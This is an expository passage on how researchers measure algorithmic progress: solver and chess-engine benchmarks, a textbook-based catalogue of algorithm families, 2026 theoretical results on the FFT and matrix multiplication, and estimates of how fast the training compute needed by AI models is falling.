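| Year | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | 2dlx__bug005 | c6288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40.66 | 1,805.21 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 0.11 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| 1998 | 0.95 | 0.04 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
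| 2001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.9 | over 3,000 |

The first instance became about 2,000 times faster to solve in seven years. At the rate Grace found in the competitions, it would have become about 4.5 times faster. Selection does not explain the whole difference, because the competition data come from a later period and Marques-Silva's times may include faster hardware.

The timing of the gains is stronger evidence. The second instance became about 16,000 times faster in two years, but only 11 times faster in the next five. Marques-Silva later compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine instances, and the large gains again came early. At least one solver could finish seven of the nine, but the 2008 solver beat the better of two 2003 solvers on only two of those seven. This is what one would expect if he chose instances that had recently become easy, since most of the progress on them would already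 have happened.

The individual times are also uncertain. In one of his tables, bf1355-638 took 1,805 seconds in 1994, and in the other it took 311 seconds with a solver from that year.

### Old and new integer-programming solvers

Running old and new solvers on many instances is more reliable. Koch and colleagues did this to get their rate of 22% a year for mixed-integer programs. The ninefold speedup they measured for linear programs works out to about 12% a year.

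Other published rates for mixed-integer programs are far higher. Grace reported a yearly doubling, based on Bixby's tests of the solver CPLEX. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling every 13 months over 21 years on 1,892 problems, which they describe as the most algorithmic progress they know of in a related field over such a period. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, cites an estimated 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015. The science advisers' report cites a similar rate from Grötschel, a 30,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2008.

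Koch and colleagues also review earlier tests that each compared two versions of CPLEX directly. Bixby's team ran one, Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling ran another, and Andrea Lodi reported a third. The table converts all these results to yearly rates.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Speedup from software | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achterberg and Wunderling | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
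| Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |
| Lodi | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% |
| Bixby's team | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* | 1991–2015 | 780,000 | 76% |
| Grötschel | 1991–2008 | 30,000 | 83% |
| Hernandez and Brown | 21 years | about 680,000 | 90% |

Koch and colleagues measured a 50-fold speedup in solvers over twenty years, whereas a yearly doubling would have made them about a million times faster. Part of the gap may be a real slowdown, since annual improvement in the direct CPLEX tests fell from 64% before 2002 to 17% afterwards. Koch and colleagues also used the best of several old solvers on each instance as their baseline, which lowers the measured speedup.

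Those reasons cannot explain why Lodi's result differs from the yearly doubling, because both cover CPLEX versions 1.2 to 11.0. Doubling every year for those 16 years would give a speedup of about 65,000 times, but Lodi's direct comparison found a speedup of 68 times. The difference probably comes from how the results were combined. Bixby's chart shows the speedup from each version to the next, and multiplying these speedups gives the total. If every step used the same instances and a geometric mean, the product would equal the direct comparison. The product can be much larger if each step leaves out the instances that showed no change in speed.

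For example, suppose instance A takes 1,000, 10 and 10 seconds with three successive versions, and instance B takes 1,000, 1,000 and 10. The last version solves both 100 times faster than the first. But an experimenter might leave B out when comparing the first two versions because it is still too hard, and leave A out when comparing the last two because it is already easy. Each comparison then shows a 100-fold gain, and multiplying them gives a 10,000-fold gain overall.

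The 22% rate is therefore the better guide for problems that were already solvable in 2001, but it is too low for those that were not.

### Tests of SAT solvers and chess programs

Fichte and colleagues needed SAT instances that were not trivial for new solvers but were still feasible on old machines. They rejected a collection from 1992–93 because a modern solver finished almost every instance in under a second. Many recent competition instances were too large to run on a computer from 1999. They settled on 200 instances that other researchers had sampled from competitions in 2009 and 2012.

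The best single new solver finished 106 instances on the old computer, while the best single old solver finished 93 on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted every instance that at least one of three solvers could finish, new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new computer tied at 124. Old solvers on the old computer finished 87, and new solvers on the new computer finished 198. Better software and better hardware therefore each added 37 instances alone, and another 37 became solvable only with both. The test does not give a yearly rate because it counts solved instances rather than measuring how much faster each one became.

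The choice of solver matters as much as the choice of instances. The old solver Grasp solved 73 instances on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one, so a test with Grasp alone would have made twenty years of hardware progress look almost useless. Siege, another old solver, solved 37 on the old computer and 93 on the new one. The winner of a 2019 competition solved only 77 on the old computer, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern machines.

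Chess allows a cleaner measurement, because testers can give one program more computing until it plays as well as another. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) compared two versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, that were released about eight years apart. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the new one, so the computing needed for the same play halved every 1.6 years, a software improvement of 54% a year. Desktop processors became about 8 times faster over the same period.

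hippke also wanted to test a much older program, and first thought of the 1997 version of Fritz. Versions of Fritz from before 2001 did not work with current testing software, so the choice fell on Rebel 6, from the mid-1990s. To match the new Stockfish, Rebel had to examine 800 times as many positions per move. Over about 25 years that is 31% a year, although positions are only a rough measure of computation when two programs do different amounts of work on each.

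A third test followed a single program, Crafty. According to brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, Crafty's author found that 15 years of new versions had added 360 Elo points on the same hardware. He also estimated that each doubling of speed added about 80 points. The software gain therefore equalled 4.5 doublings of speed, a factor of about 23 over the 15 years, or 23% a year.

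These tests all concern one game, and their yearly rates range from 23% to 54%, depending on the program and the period. The share of improvement due to software also varies. It is about a third for Crafty, assuming hardware became a thousand times faster, while hippke puts it at 50 to 70% for Stockfish, depending on the rating list, and 77% for the gain from Rebel to Stockfish. The share grows with the length of the comparison because extra computing adds fewer and fewer rating points, so hippke advises against quoting any fixed percentage.

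### Instances the old method never finishes

When hippke first ran Rebel against Stockfish at full speed, Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed only that the gap was large. A second run of 1,911 games produced 18 draws and no wins for Rebel, just enough to estimate the gap at 941 points, give or take 63. The same problem arises whenever an old solver reaches its time limit. Statisticians call such a measurement censored, because the experimenter learns only that the true time is longer than the limit.

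When a method doesn't finish an instance within the time limit, an experimenter can drop the instance or count it as if it had finished at the limit. Suppose an old method would take 100 seconds, 1,000 seconds and 10 million seconds on three instances, and a new method takes 10, 20 and 100 seconds. The speedups are 10, 50 and 100,000, with a geometric mean of about 370. With a limit of 24 hours (86,400 seconds), the old method doesn't finish the third instance. Dropping that instance gives a geometric mean of about 22, and counting it at the limit gives about 76. Both figures are too low because they leave out most or all of the gain on the third instance.

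Hernandez and Brown therefore consider their integer-programming rate conservative, since the weaker early solvers probably reached the time limit more often. The tests that Koch and colleagues review support this. In Achterberg and Wunderling's comparison, the old version of CPLEX ran out of time on 732 of 2,928 instances and the new version on 87. In Lodi's comparison, the old version solved 15% of the instances within the limit and the new version 67%. Bixby's team found an average speedup factor of 12 overall, but 528 on instances that took the old version more than 27 hours.

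Some researchers penalize a timeout by counting it as 10 or 100 times the time limit. This can exaggerate progress as easily as the other methods can hide it. Koch and colleagues showed that the apparent speedup on one benchmark could range from a factor of 37 to a factor of 8,125, depending on the limit and penalty used.

Raising the time limit from 2 to 24 hours would let the old solvers finish only 14 more of the integer programs that Koch and colleagues tested. Grace excluded timeouts from her average rates but included them in her medians. A median works only if the old method finishes at least half of the instances, but on the main MIPLIB benchmark the old solvers finished 38%.

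Leaving out unfinished instances can also hide a lack of progress. An instance could enter that benchmark only if at least one solver of the time could solve it within four hours, and Koch and colleagues excluded any that the new solvers could not finish in six. Those rules make the test practical, but they remove the problems on which twenty years of work had made the least progress. Among Marques-Silva's SAT instances, c6288 was not solved by any of the solvers he listed from 1994 to 2008, so any average of speedups would have to leave it out.

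## Counting computing steps across textbook algorithms

Researchers can avoid choosing problems because of their results by using a list that other people made for a different purpose. Sherry and Thompson used textbooks. For 113 algorithm families, they compared how many steps the first known algorithm and later ones need. They calculated these steps instead of running the programs, so they didn't have to get decades-old code working or deal with old solvers that hit a time limit. The drawback is that a lower step count may bring a large practical gain or none.

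### A list taken from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson reviewed computer science courses at 20 leading universities and picked 11 commonly taught subfields, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each subfield they took one prominent textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 books. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it directly. The second condition excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They traced the history of each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. The average family of algorithms for a problem has eight members, but only 1.44 improvements on the first algorithm by their measure.

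This rule leaves much less room for hindsight than the choice of one production-planning model, because a textbook author in the 1960s could not favor problems based on progress made in the 1980s. Some upward bias probably remains, since an author in the 2010s could, and may have preferred problems with ingenious fast solutions because they are good to teach. Every family also counts equally, and a textbook author's interest is used as a proxy for economic value.

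### How steps grow with the size of the problem

Suppose an algorithm needs 0.5(n² + n) steps to sort n file names, or 500,500 steps for a thousand names. When n is large, nearly all of the steps come from the n² term, so computer scientists drop the smaller term and the factor of 0.5 and write O(n²). This means that for large n the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of n². The notation describes how the number of steps grows with n. If the list doubles in length, an n² algorithm takes about four times as many steps. The table shows how much common growth rates differ, using base-2 logarithms.

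| Growth rate | Typical task | Steps at n = 1,000 | Steps at n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| log n | Finding a name in a sorted list | 10 | 20 |
| n | Adding up a list | 1,000 | 1 million |
| n log n | Merge sort | 10,000 | 20 million |
| n² | Insertion sort | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every subset of a list | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ |

Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the rate at which the number of computing steps grows with problem size. They calculate yearly improvement as the constant rate that would compound to the total saving in steps at a chosen problem size.

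If an algorithm family moves from n² to n log n steps over 20 years, the annual rate of improvement from that one discovery depends on the problem size, n. At n = 1,000, the saving is 1,000,000 ÷ 9,966, or about 100-fold. The twentieth root of 100 is 1.26, so the family improved by 26% a year. At n = 1 million, the saving is about 50,000-fold, or 72% a year, and at n = 1 billion it is 33 million-fold, or 138% a year.

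The estimated rate also depends on the period chosen. In the largest-sum family, all the improvements came between 1977 and 1982, when the best algorithm went from n³ steps to n. At n = 1 million, that trillionfold improvement averages about 25,000% a year over those five years, but 93% a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019.

### Half the families barely improve

Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates of improvement for 110 of the 113 families. Just under half showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family's rate depends heavily on the size of the problem.

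Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms with hardware using SPECint, a benchmark of processor speed. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, they reported that hardware had improved about 50,000-fold since 1978, which is about 32% a year if the period ends in 2017. The last column of the table uses that rate to compare algorithmic and hardware progress by counting doublings, as in the comparison of Grace's six areas.

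| Problem size | Median family's yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's progress as a share of hardware's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 21% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% | 89% |

At a million and a billion items, the median falls within Grace's range of 50 to 100%. This is weak support for that range, because the median varies with problem size. It is 21% at a thousand items and matches hardware progress only at about a trillion.

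The draft grouped the algorithms into 128 families and had the same three medians, so the result does not depend on exactly where one family ends and the next begins. It could have, because nearly half the families are close to zero and a few more such families would lower the median sharply.

The families with enormous gains mostly went from exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, to polynomial growth, such as n³. One example is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying several matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) that takes the fewest multiplications of numbers. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives an example with three matrices, which are 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications, and starting with the last two takes 280. For n matrices, checking every order takes exponential time, but a method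 from 1973 needs about n³ steps and one from 1981 needs about n log n.

For a chain of 1,000 matrices, the number of possible orders has nearly 600 digits, so the measured gain is enormous. A chain of ten matrices has only 4,862 orders, which a computer can check almost instantly. Sherry and Thompson use the same three problem sizes for every algorithm family, whether or not anyone has problems that large.

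The starting point also inflates these gains, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method too slow to use on large instances. For optimal binary search trees, which are structures for looking up stored items quickly, the brute-force method takes exponential time. Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ steps in 1971, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n in the same year. The catalogue therefore records a huge improvement, although the first practical method and the best one appeared within months of each other.

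### Constants, typical inputs and hopeless problems

Dropping constant factors can change the estimated rate of improvement considerably. For a move from n² to n log n steps at n = 1 million, including the constants from Cormen and colleagues' sorting example reduces the saving from 50,000-fold to 2,000-fold, and the rate over 20 years from 72% to 46% a year. At n = 1,000, the saving with constants is only fourfold, and the rate falls from 26% to 7% a year.

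If constants usually grew as algorithms became more sophisticated, the whole catalogue would overstate progress. To test for this, Sherry and Thompson needed full step counts, but only 11% of the papers gave one. They reconstructed the others where they could from pseudocode, the program outline that authors usually publish. For example, the pseudocode for counting sort has four loops that each run n times, which makes 4n steps. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and the improvements in those families were nearly identical with and without constants.

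That is good evidence for the families Sherry and Thompson could check. They acknowledge that the other 35% probably include many of the most complicated algorithms, which are harder to reconstruct and more likely to have large constants.

They also count steps for the worst possible input. Most papers report that number, and it requires no assumptions about which inputs people will have. But it can miss real improvements. The sorting method quicksort takes about n² steps on an unlucky input, which is worse than merge sort, so it would not count as progress over merge sort. On typical inputs, quicksort takes about n log n steps and is often faster in practice.

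The worst-case count misses even more on problems that remain exponential. Sherry and Thompson treat a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no improvement, because large instances remain out of reach. No known exact algorithm for integer programming avoids exponential time in the worst case, so a worst-case count with this rule would show no progress there, even though Koch and colleagues found that solvers had become 50 times faster on real instances over twenty years.

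The rule also leaves out some new theoretical results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes an algorithm for subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The algorithm takes on the order of 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with 2^(0.5n) for the classic method. With 100 numbers and equal constant factors, that would halve the number of steps.

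### Matrix multiplication that nobody runs

Matrix multiplication shows the opposite error: the catalogue records progress that no computer has used. The standard way to multiply two N by N matrices takes about N³ steps. Since 1969, researchers have found methods with lower exponents. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the main records. The table shows what some of them would save on 1,000 by 1,000 matrices if all constant factors were equal.

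| Method | Exponent | Saving over the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 3.8-fold |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.376 | 75-fold |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 77-fold |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 178-fold |

Measured in steps, the 1990 method is a 20-fold improvement over Strassen's at this size. But the constant factors in that method and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of any of them. The five records that Fortnow and Gasarch list between 1990 and August 2026 together reduced the step count by only about another 3%.

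OpenAI's result in October 2026 was a much bigger step. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Most experts had expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2 or very close to it. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, an exponent of 2 would have reduced the number of steps by a further factor of 5.6.

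### Memory and parallel computing

A step count weights every step equally, but a processor often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, therefore applied the same method to the memory that algorithms need beyond their input and output. They covered 118 families, five more than the original catalogue, because they separated some problems that were grouped together there.

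In nearly 80% of the families, no algorithm since the first has slowed the growth of memory use with input size. One reason is that memory use had less room to improve than the number of computing steps. In 84% of families, the best algorithm needs extra memory that grows no faster than the input, whereas only 39% have an algorithm whose steps grow that slowly. Where memory use did improve, it usually improved quickly. At every problem size Rome and colleagues tested, the gains outpaced the 3% a year by which access to main memory has sped up since 2000.

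In 17% of families, the algorithm with the fewest steps is not the one that needs the least memory. A single rate of progress for such a family is somewhat arbitrary, because a user who is short of memory may be unable to run the algorithm with the fewest steps.

Sherry and Thompson also left out parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors. A 2024 thesis by D. Tontici, *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, covers them. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the thesis as finding that over half the problems have at least one parallel algorithm, with typical speedups ranging from 10- to 100-fold on a personal computer to about a millionfold on a supercomputer. These algorithms finish sooner but don't reduce the total computation, so they are not algorithmic progress in the sense of less computation for the same task.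 They let people benefit from hardware with more processors.

### Approximate answers

Many users would accept a slightly worse answer if it came much sooner. Finding the shortest round trip through one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, according to Li and colleagues. An approximate method that takes about n³ steps for n stops can find a route through up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and guarantees that the route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

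Li and colleagues analyzed 332 approximation algorithms across the same 118 problems. Only about 20% of the problems had benefited from approximation, but some of the gains were very large. Computer scientists consider some problems intractable because exact solutions seem to require more than polynomial time. Between a quarter and a third of these can be approximated in polynomial time. If approximate answers are acceptable, the share of all problems with a linear-time algorithm rises from 35% to 43%.

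Li and colleagues also calculated yearly rates. They found no noticeable speedup for 85 to 90% of problems at any size or error tolerance they tried, but a few problems had rates above 1,000% a year. These rates are not directly comparable with Sherry and Thompson's, because Li and colleagues divide the steps of today's best exact algorithm by those of today's best approximate one, and spread the ratio over the years since the problem's first algorithm. A faster exact algorithm would shrink the ratio and make approximation appear to have progressed more slowly.

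Whether a faster approximate method counts as algorithmic progress depends on how accurate the answer must be. A method that guarantees a route within 50% of the shortest is an enormous improvement on exact search if such a route was always good enough, but not if the task is to find the shortest one. The guarantee can also be poor. About 15% of the algorithms in Li and colleagues' collection can be off by more than 10, or by more than a factor of 10, on large problems.

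### How much room is left

The share of known families that improved in a decade fell from about a third in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. Liu investigated whether the share fell because many algorithms could not get any better. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps. If the number of steps in the best known algorithm grows at the same rate as the lower bound, only the constant factor can still improve.

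Any algorithm that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs a minimum number of comparisons. A list of n items can be in n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n. For 1,000 items the minimum is about 8,530, and merge sort needs at most about 9,000, so almost no further reduction is possible.

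Liu found that 64% of the 113 families already had an algorithm with the best possible growth rate. In another 15%, the remaining gap was smaller than a factor of n, and only four families still had room for an exponential speedup. Forecasters should therefore not extend the historical rates of families that have reached their lower bound. A family that improved by 50% a year until then will improve by 0% a year afterwards on this measure.

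Some of these bounds rest on unproved conjectures. One is the bound for edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another, which biologists use to compare DNA sequences. An algorithm from 1968 takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and in 2015 two teams showed that this was essentially optimal if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm for SAT can do much better in the worst case than trying every assignment. Liu counted the problem as settled because most computer scientists believed the hypothesis.

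*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a disproof of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The strong version implies the ordinary one, so if the disproof is correct, both are false and the argument that edit distance needs n² steps fails. Liu's 64% would then include at least one family for which it is again unknown whether a faster exact algorithm exists.

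### The Fourier transform in 2026

The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all use it. Computing it directly from n samples takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n steps. For six decades nobody found a method with a lower growth rate.

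On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that is asymptotically faster than the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 10⁻¹³ (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). At n = 1 million, the FFT takes about 20 million steps. If the constant factors are equal, the new algorithm would save about three steps in every ten trillion, which is far less than one step at this size. Cook described it as having "absolutely no practical value, for now", and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to deploy it soon.

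OpenAI's result for multiplying large whole numbers, released the same day, has an even smaller saving, with an initial ε of 2⁻¹⁸², according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). Harvey, who helped develop the previous record method, still called the improvement enormous. For very large n, it exceeds every gain in the growth rate since 1971, and it breaks a limit that most experts thought was final. Theorists and forecasters can therefore reasonably disagree about how much progress the result represents.

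The second Fourier result was much stronger. On November 24 OpenAI proved that the transform needs at least about n√(log n) steps, and that a method exists whose growth rate comes arbitrarily close to this. Both parts have been verified with the proof checker Lean. If the constants were equal, the new method would take about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million at n = 1 million, where log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The reduction would be 3.2-fold at a thousand samples and 5.5-fold at a billion.

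The constants are unlikely to be equal. Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI's paper gives neither an implementation nor explicit constants for the new method. OpenAI's step count also leaves out moving data and accessing memory, which take up most of the running time of real FFT programs. If the new method's constant were ten times as large as the FFT's, the method would need fewer steps only on signals longer than about 10³⁰ samples. Maier expects medical imaging and audio software to keep using the FFT.

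The result would still count as progress under Sherry and Thompson's formula. The direct n² method is older than 1940, the earliest year they count from. From 1940 to 2026, the FFT alone gives this family a 13% annual improvement at n = 1 million, and the new method would raise that to 15%.

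## Estimating the training compute needed for a fixed AI performance

Sherry and Thompson could calculate how many steps a textbook algorithm needs, but nobody can calculate in advance how long a neural network must train to recognize 80% of a set of photographs. Researchers therefore measure the compute or infer it from published results. Some have trained old and new models to the same score and counted the operations. Others have fitted a formula to many models that differ in size, data and date. The best-known estimates, which come from fitted formulas, are that the required compute halves every eight to nine months, but work since 2025 has made them look much less certain.

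### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown used the direct method in 2020. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet's test photographs. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with public code, until each one matched that accuracy. The training compute is the number of operations per photograph, times the number of photographs per pass through the training set, times the number of passes. The table shows the networks that each set a new efficiency record.

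| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from cheaper passes | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, took more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many passes. By 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44. This means it halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.68 per year.

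The factor of 44 depends partly on training details that have little to do with the quality of the networks. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Had its creators stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also replaced sudden drops in the learning rate (which sets how far each training step adjusts the network) with a smooth decline. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing the final accuracy. At a halving time of 16 months, that equals 16 to 32 months of progress. However, developers had tuned only AlexNet for this level of accuracy, so tuning the later networks for it could only have increased the gain.

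Progress was faster on other tasks. In translation, a Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, a halving time of six months. But Hernandez and Brown had looked for tasks that attracted heavy investment and where people already agreed that progress had been large. They left open whether other tasks would show similar gains.

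### Adding time to a scaling law

The halving time can also change with the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated it for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only the network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. Early models can reach an easy target with more compute, so better methods seem to matter less. An early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target.

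Erdil and Besiroglu therefore estimated one rate from all the models together. They started from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources that went into it, and let the value of those resources grow with time. The version for language models is easier to follow. It builds on a law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

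L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each one shrinks as N or D grows.

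To include algorithmic progress, the augmented law multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially:

L = E + A / (N · e^(pt))^α + B / (D · e^(qt))^β

Here t is the number of years from a reference date to the model's publication. The rates p and q measure how fast each parameter and each token become more effective. If q is 0.69, one token in next year's model is as effective as two tokens in this year's. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years.

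The regression finds the values that best fit the losses of real models. It estimates the effect of extra parameters or tokens on loss from models of different sizes released around the same time, and the effect of a year from similarly sized models released at different times. Dividing the effect of a year by the effect of extra parameters or tokens gives the rate of progress.

### Nine months for vision, eight for language

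For vision, Erdil and Besiroglu predicted accuracy instead of loss, and used training compute in place of the number of parameters. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.5 per year, with a range from 1.4 to 8.

Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why their estimate is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and a retrained AlexNet benefits from modern software, which hides some of the progress. Neither explains much of the difference. AlexNet's first guess is right about 63% of the time, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for a 60% target is still only 7.7 months. Faster software doesn't change the number of operations counted. The studies also differ in method, since Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network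 when it reached the target, while Erdil and Besiroglu used published models at their final accuracy. In any case, 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, applies the augmented law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had results on at least one of three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues fitted separate values of A and B for each collection and left out E because they could not estimate it well from their data.

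Ho and colleagues' fitted data exponent β is 0.040, so doubling the training data reduces the data term by 2.7%. A year of progress reduces it by about 3.5%, somewhat more than doubling the data does. Dividing the yearly effect of 0.036 by the exponent of 0.040 gives q = 0.90. For parameters, 0.004 divided by 0.068 gives p = 0.06. The sum is 0.96, so the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or just under nine months. When they repeated the fit on many resampled versions of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

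The split between the two yearly effects is unreliable, even though these values seem to show that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. Neither effect differs significantly from zero by itself. In the resampled data, one tends to come out high when the other comes out low, so their total is much better determined than either effect alone. The formula also cannot separate better algorithms from better training text.

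The overall estimate changed little when Ho and colleagues changed the formula. They tried about 90 variants, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Adding a term for the size of each model's vocabulary gave 8.0 months. Direct comparisons were less consistent. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, halved about every 6 months, while the halving time for Megatron-LM, also from 2019, was 15 months.

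The fitted trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies that better methods had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues found no gain that large, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any models in their data. Few early researchers trained models large enough for such a comparison. The 22,000-fold estimate therefore depends on the formula holding where there are no models to test it.

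### Labs choose how much compute to use

Under the augmented law, all models from the same date have equally good algorithms. But some labs have better methods than others, and a lab can use small experiments to learn how good its methods are before it decides how much to spend on a large model. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can distort the estimated rate in either direction.

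Suppose the labs with the best methods also train on the most data. Their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the formula accounts for methods only through the date. Part of the gain from better methods is therefore credited to data, which makes the estimated data exponent β too high. Data then looks more useful than it is, so a year of progress seems equivalent to a smaller increase in data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the labs with the best methods train on less data, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

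Whitfill gives an argument for each possibility. A firm that is good at building large datasets is probably good at designing algorithms too. But a firm with better algorithms may not need as much data. In Whitfill's example, Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the leading model after training on a modest dataset. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more data.

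To calculate the size of the error, Whitfill simplified the law to the data term alone. Let q be the true yearly rate of progress and s the yearly growth of training sets, both as natural logarithms. Let k describe how the hidden quality of a lab's methods varies with the size of its dataset among models of the same date. If k is 0.25, a lab with twice as much data also gets about 19% more out of each token. In a large sample, Whitfill's result is equivalent to

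estimated rate = (q − k·s) / (1 + k).

If training sets grew over time and k is above −1, the estimate is correct when k is zero, too low when k is positive, and too high when k is negative.

Whitfill then simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. The simulation assumed true progress of 45% a year, about half of what they had found, and gave each model a random hidden quality.

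| Correlation between hidden quality and dataset size | Estimated progress per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 50 months |
| True rate | 45% | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% | 9 months |

These percentages are continuously compounded, so 45% means a factor of 1.57 over a year. The last row shows that a halving time like the published ones could come from progress half as fast as it implies. The results also depend on how much methods differ between labs. Whitfill had to assume this amount and warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously. But the published confidence intervals don't account for this kind of error, so even a modest correlation would make them too narrow.

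### Is the published rate nine times too high?

Whitfill also offered some evidence about the direction. Researchers can run experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, so differences between labs cannot affect the result. These give a data exponent of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' regression gave 0.040. If 0.37 is right and the yearly effect of 0.036 stays the same, the rate of progress in using data is 0.10 instead of 0.90, so the published figure is about nine times too high.

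The factor of nine applies to a logarithmic rate, so it changes the forecast substantially. At a rate of 0.90, the training compute needed for a fixed performance falls by a factor of 2.5 per year and halves every nine months, while at a rate of 0.10 it falls by a factor of about 1.1 per year and halves about every seven years. Whitfill calls this a "first-pass argument" and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

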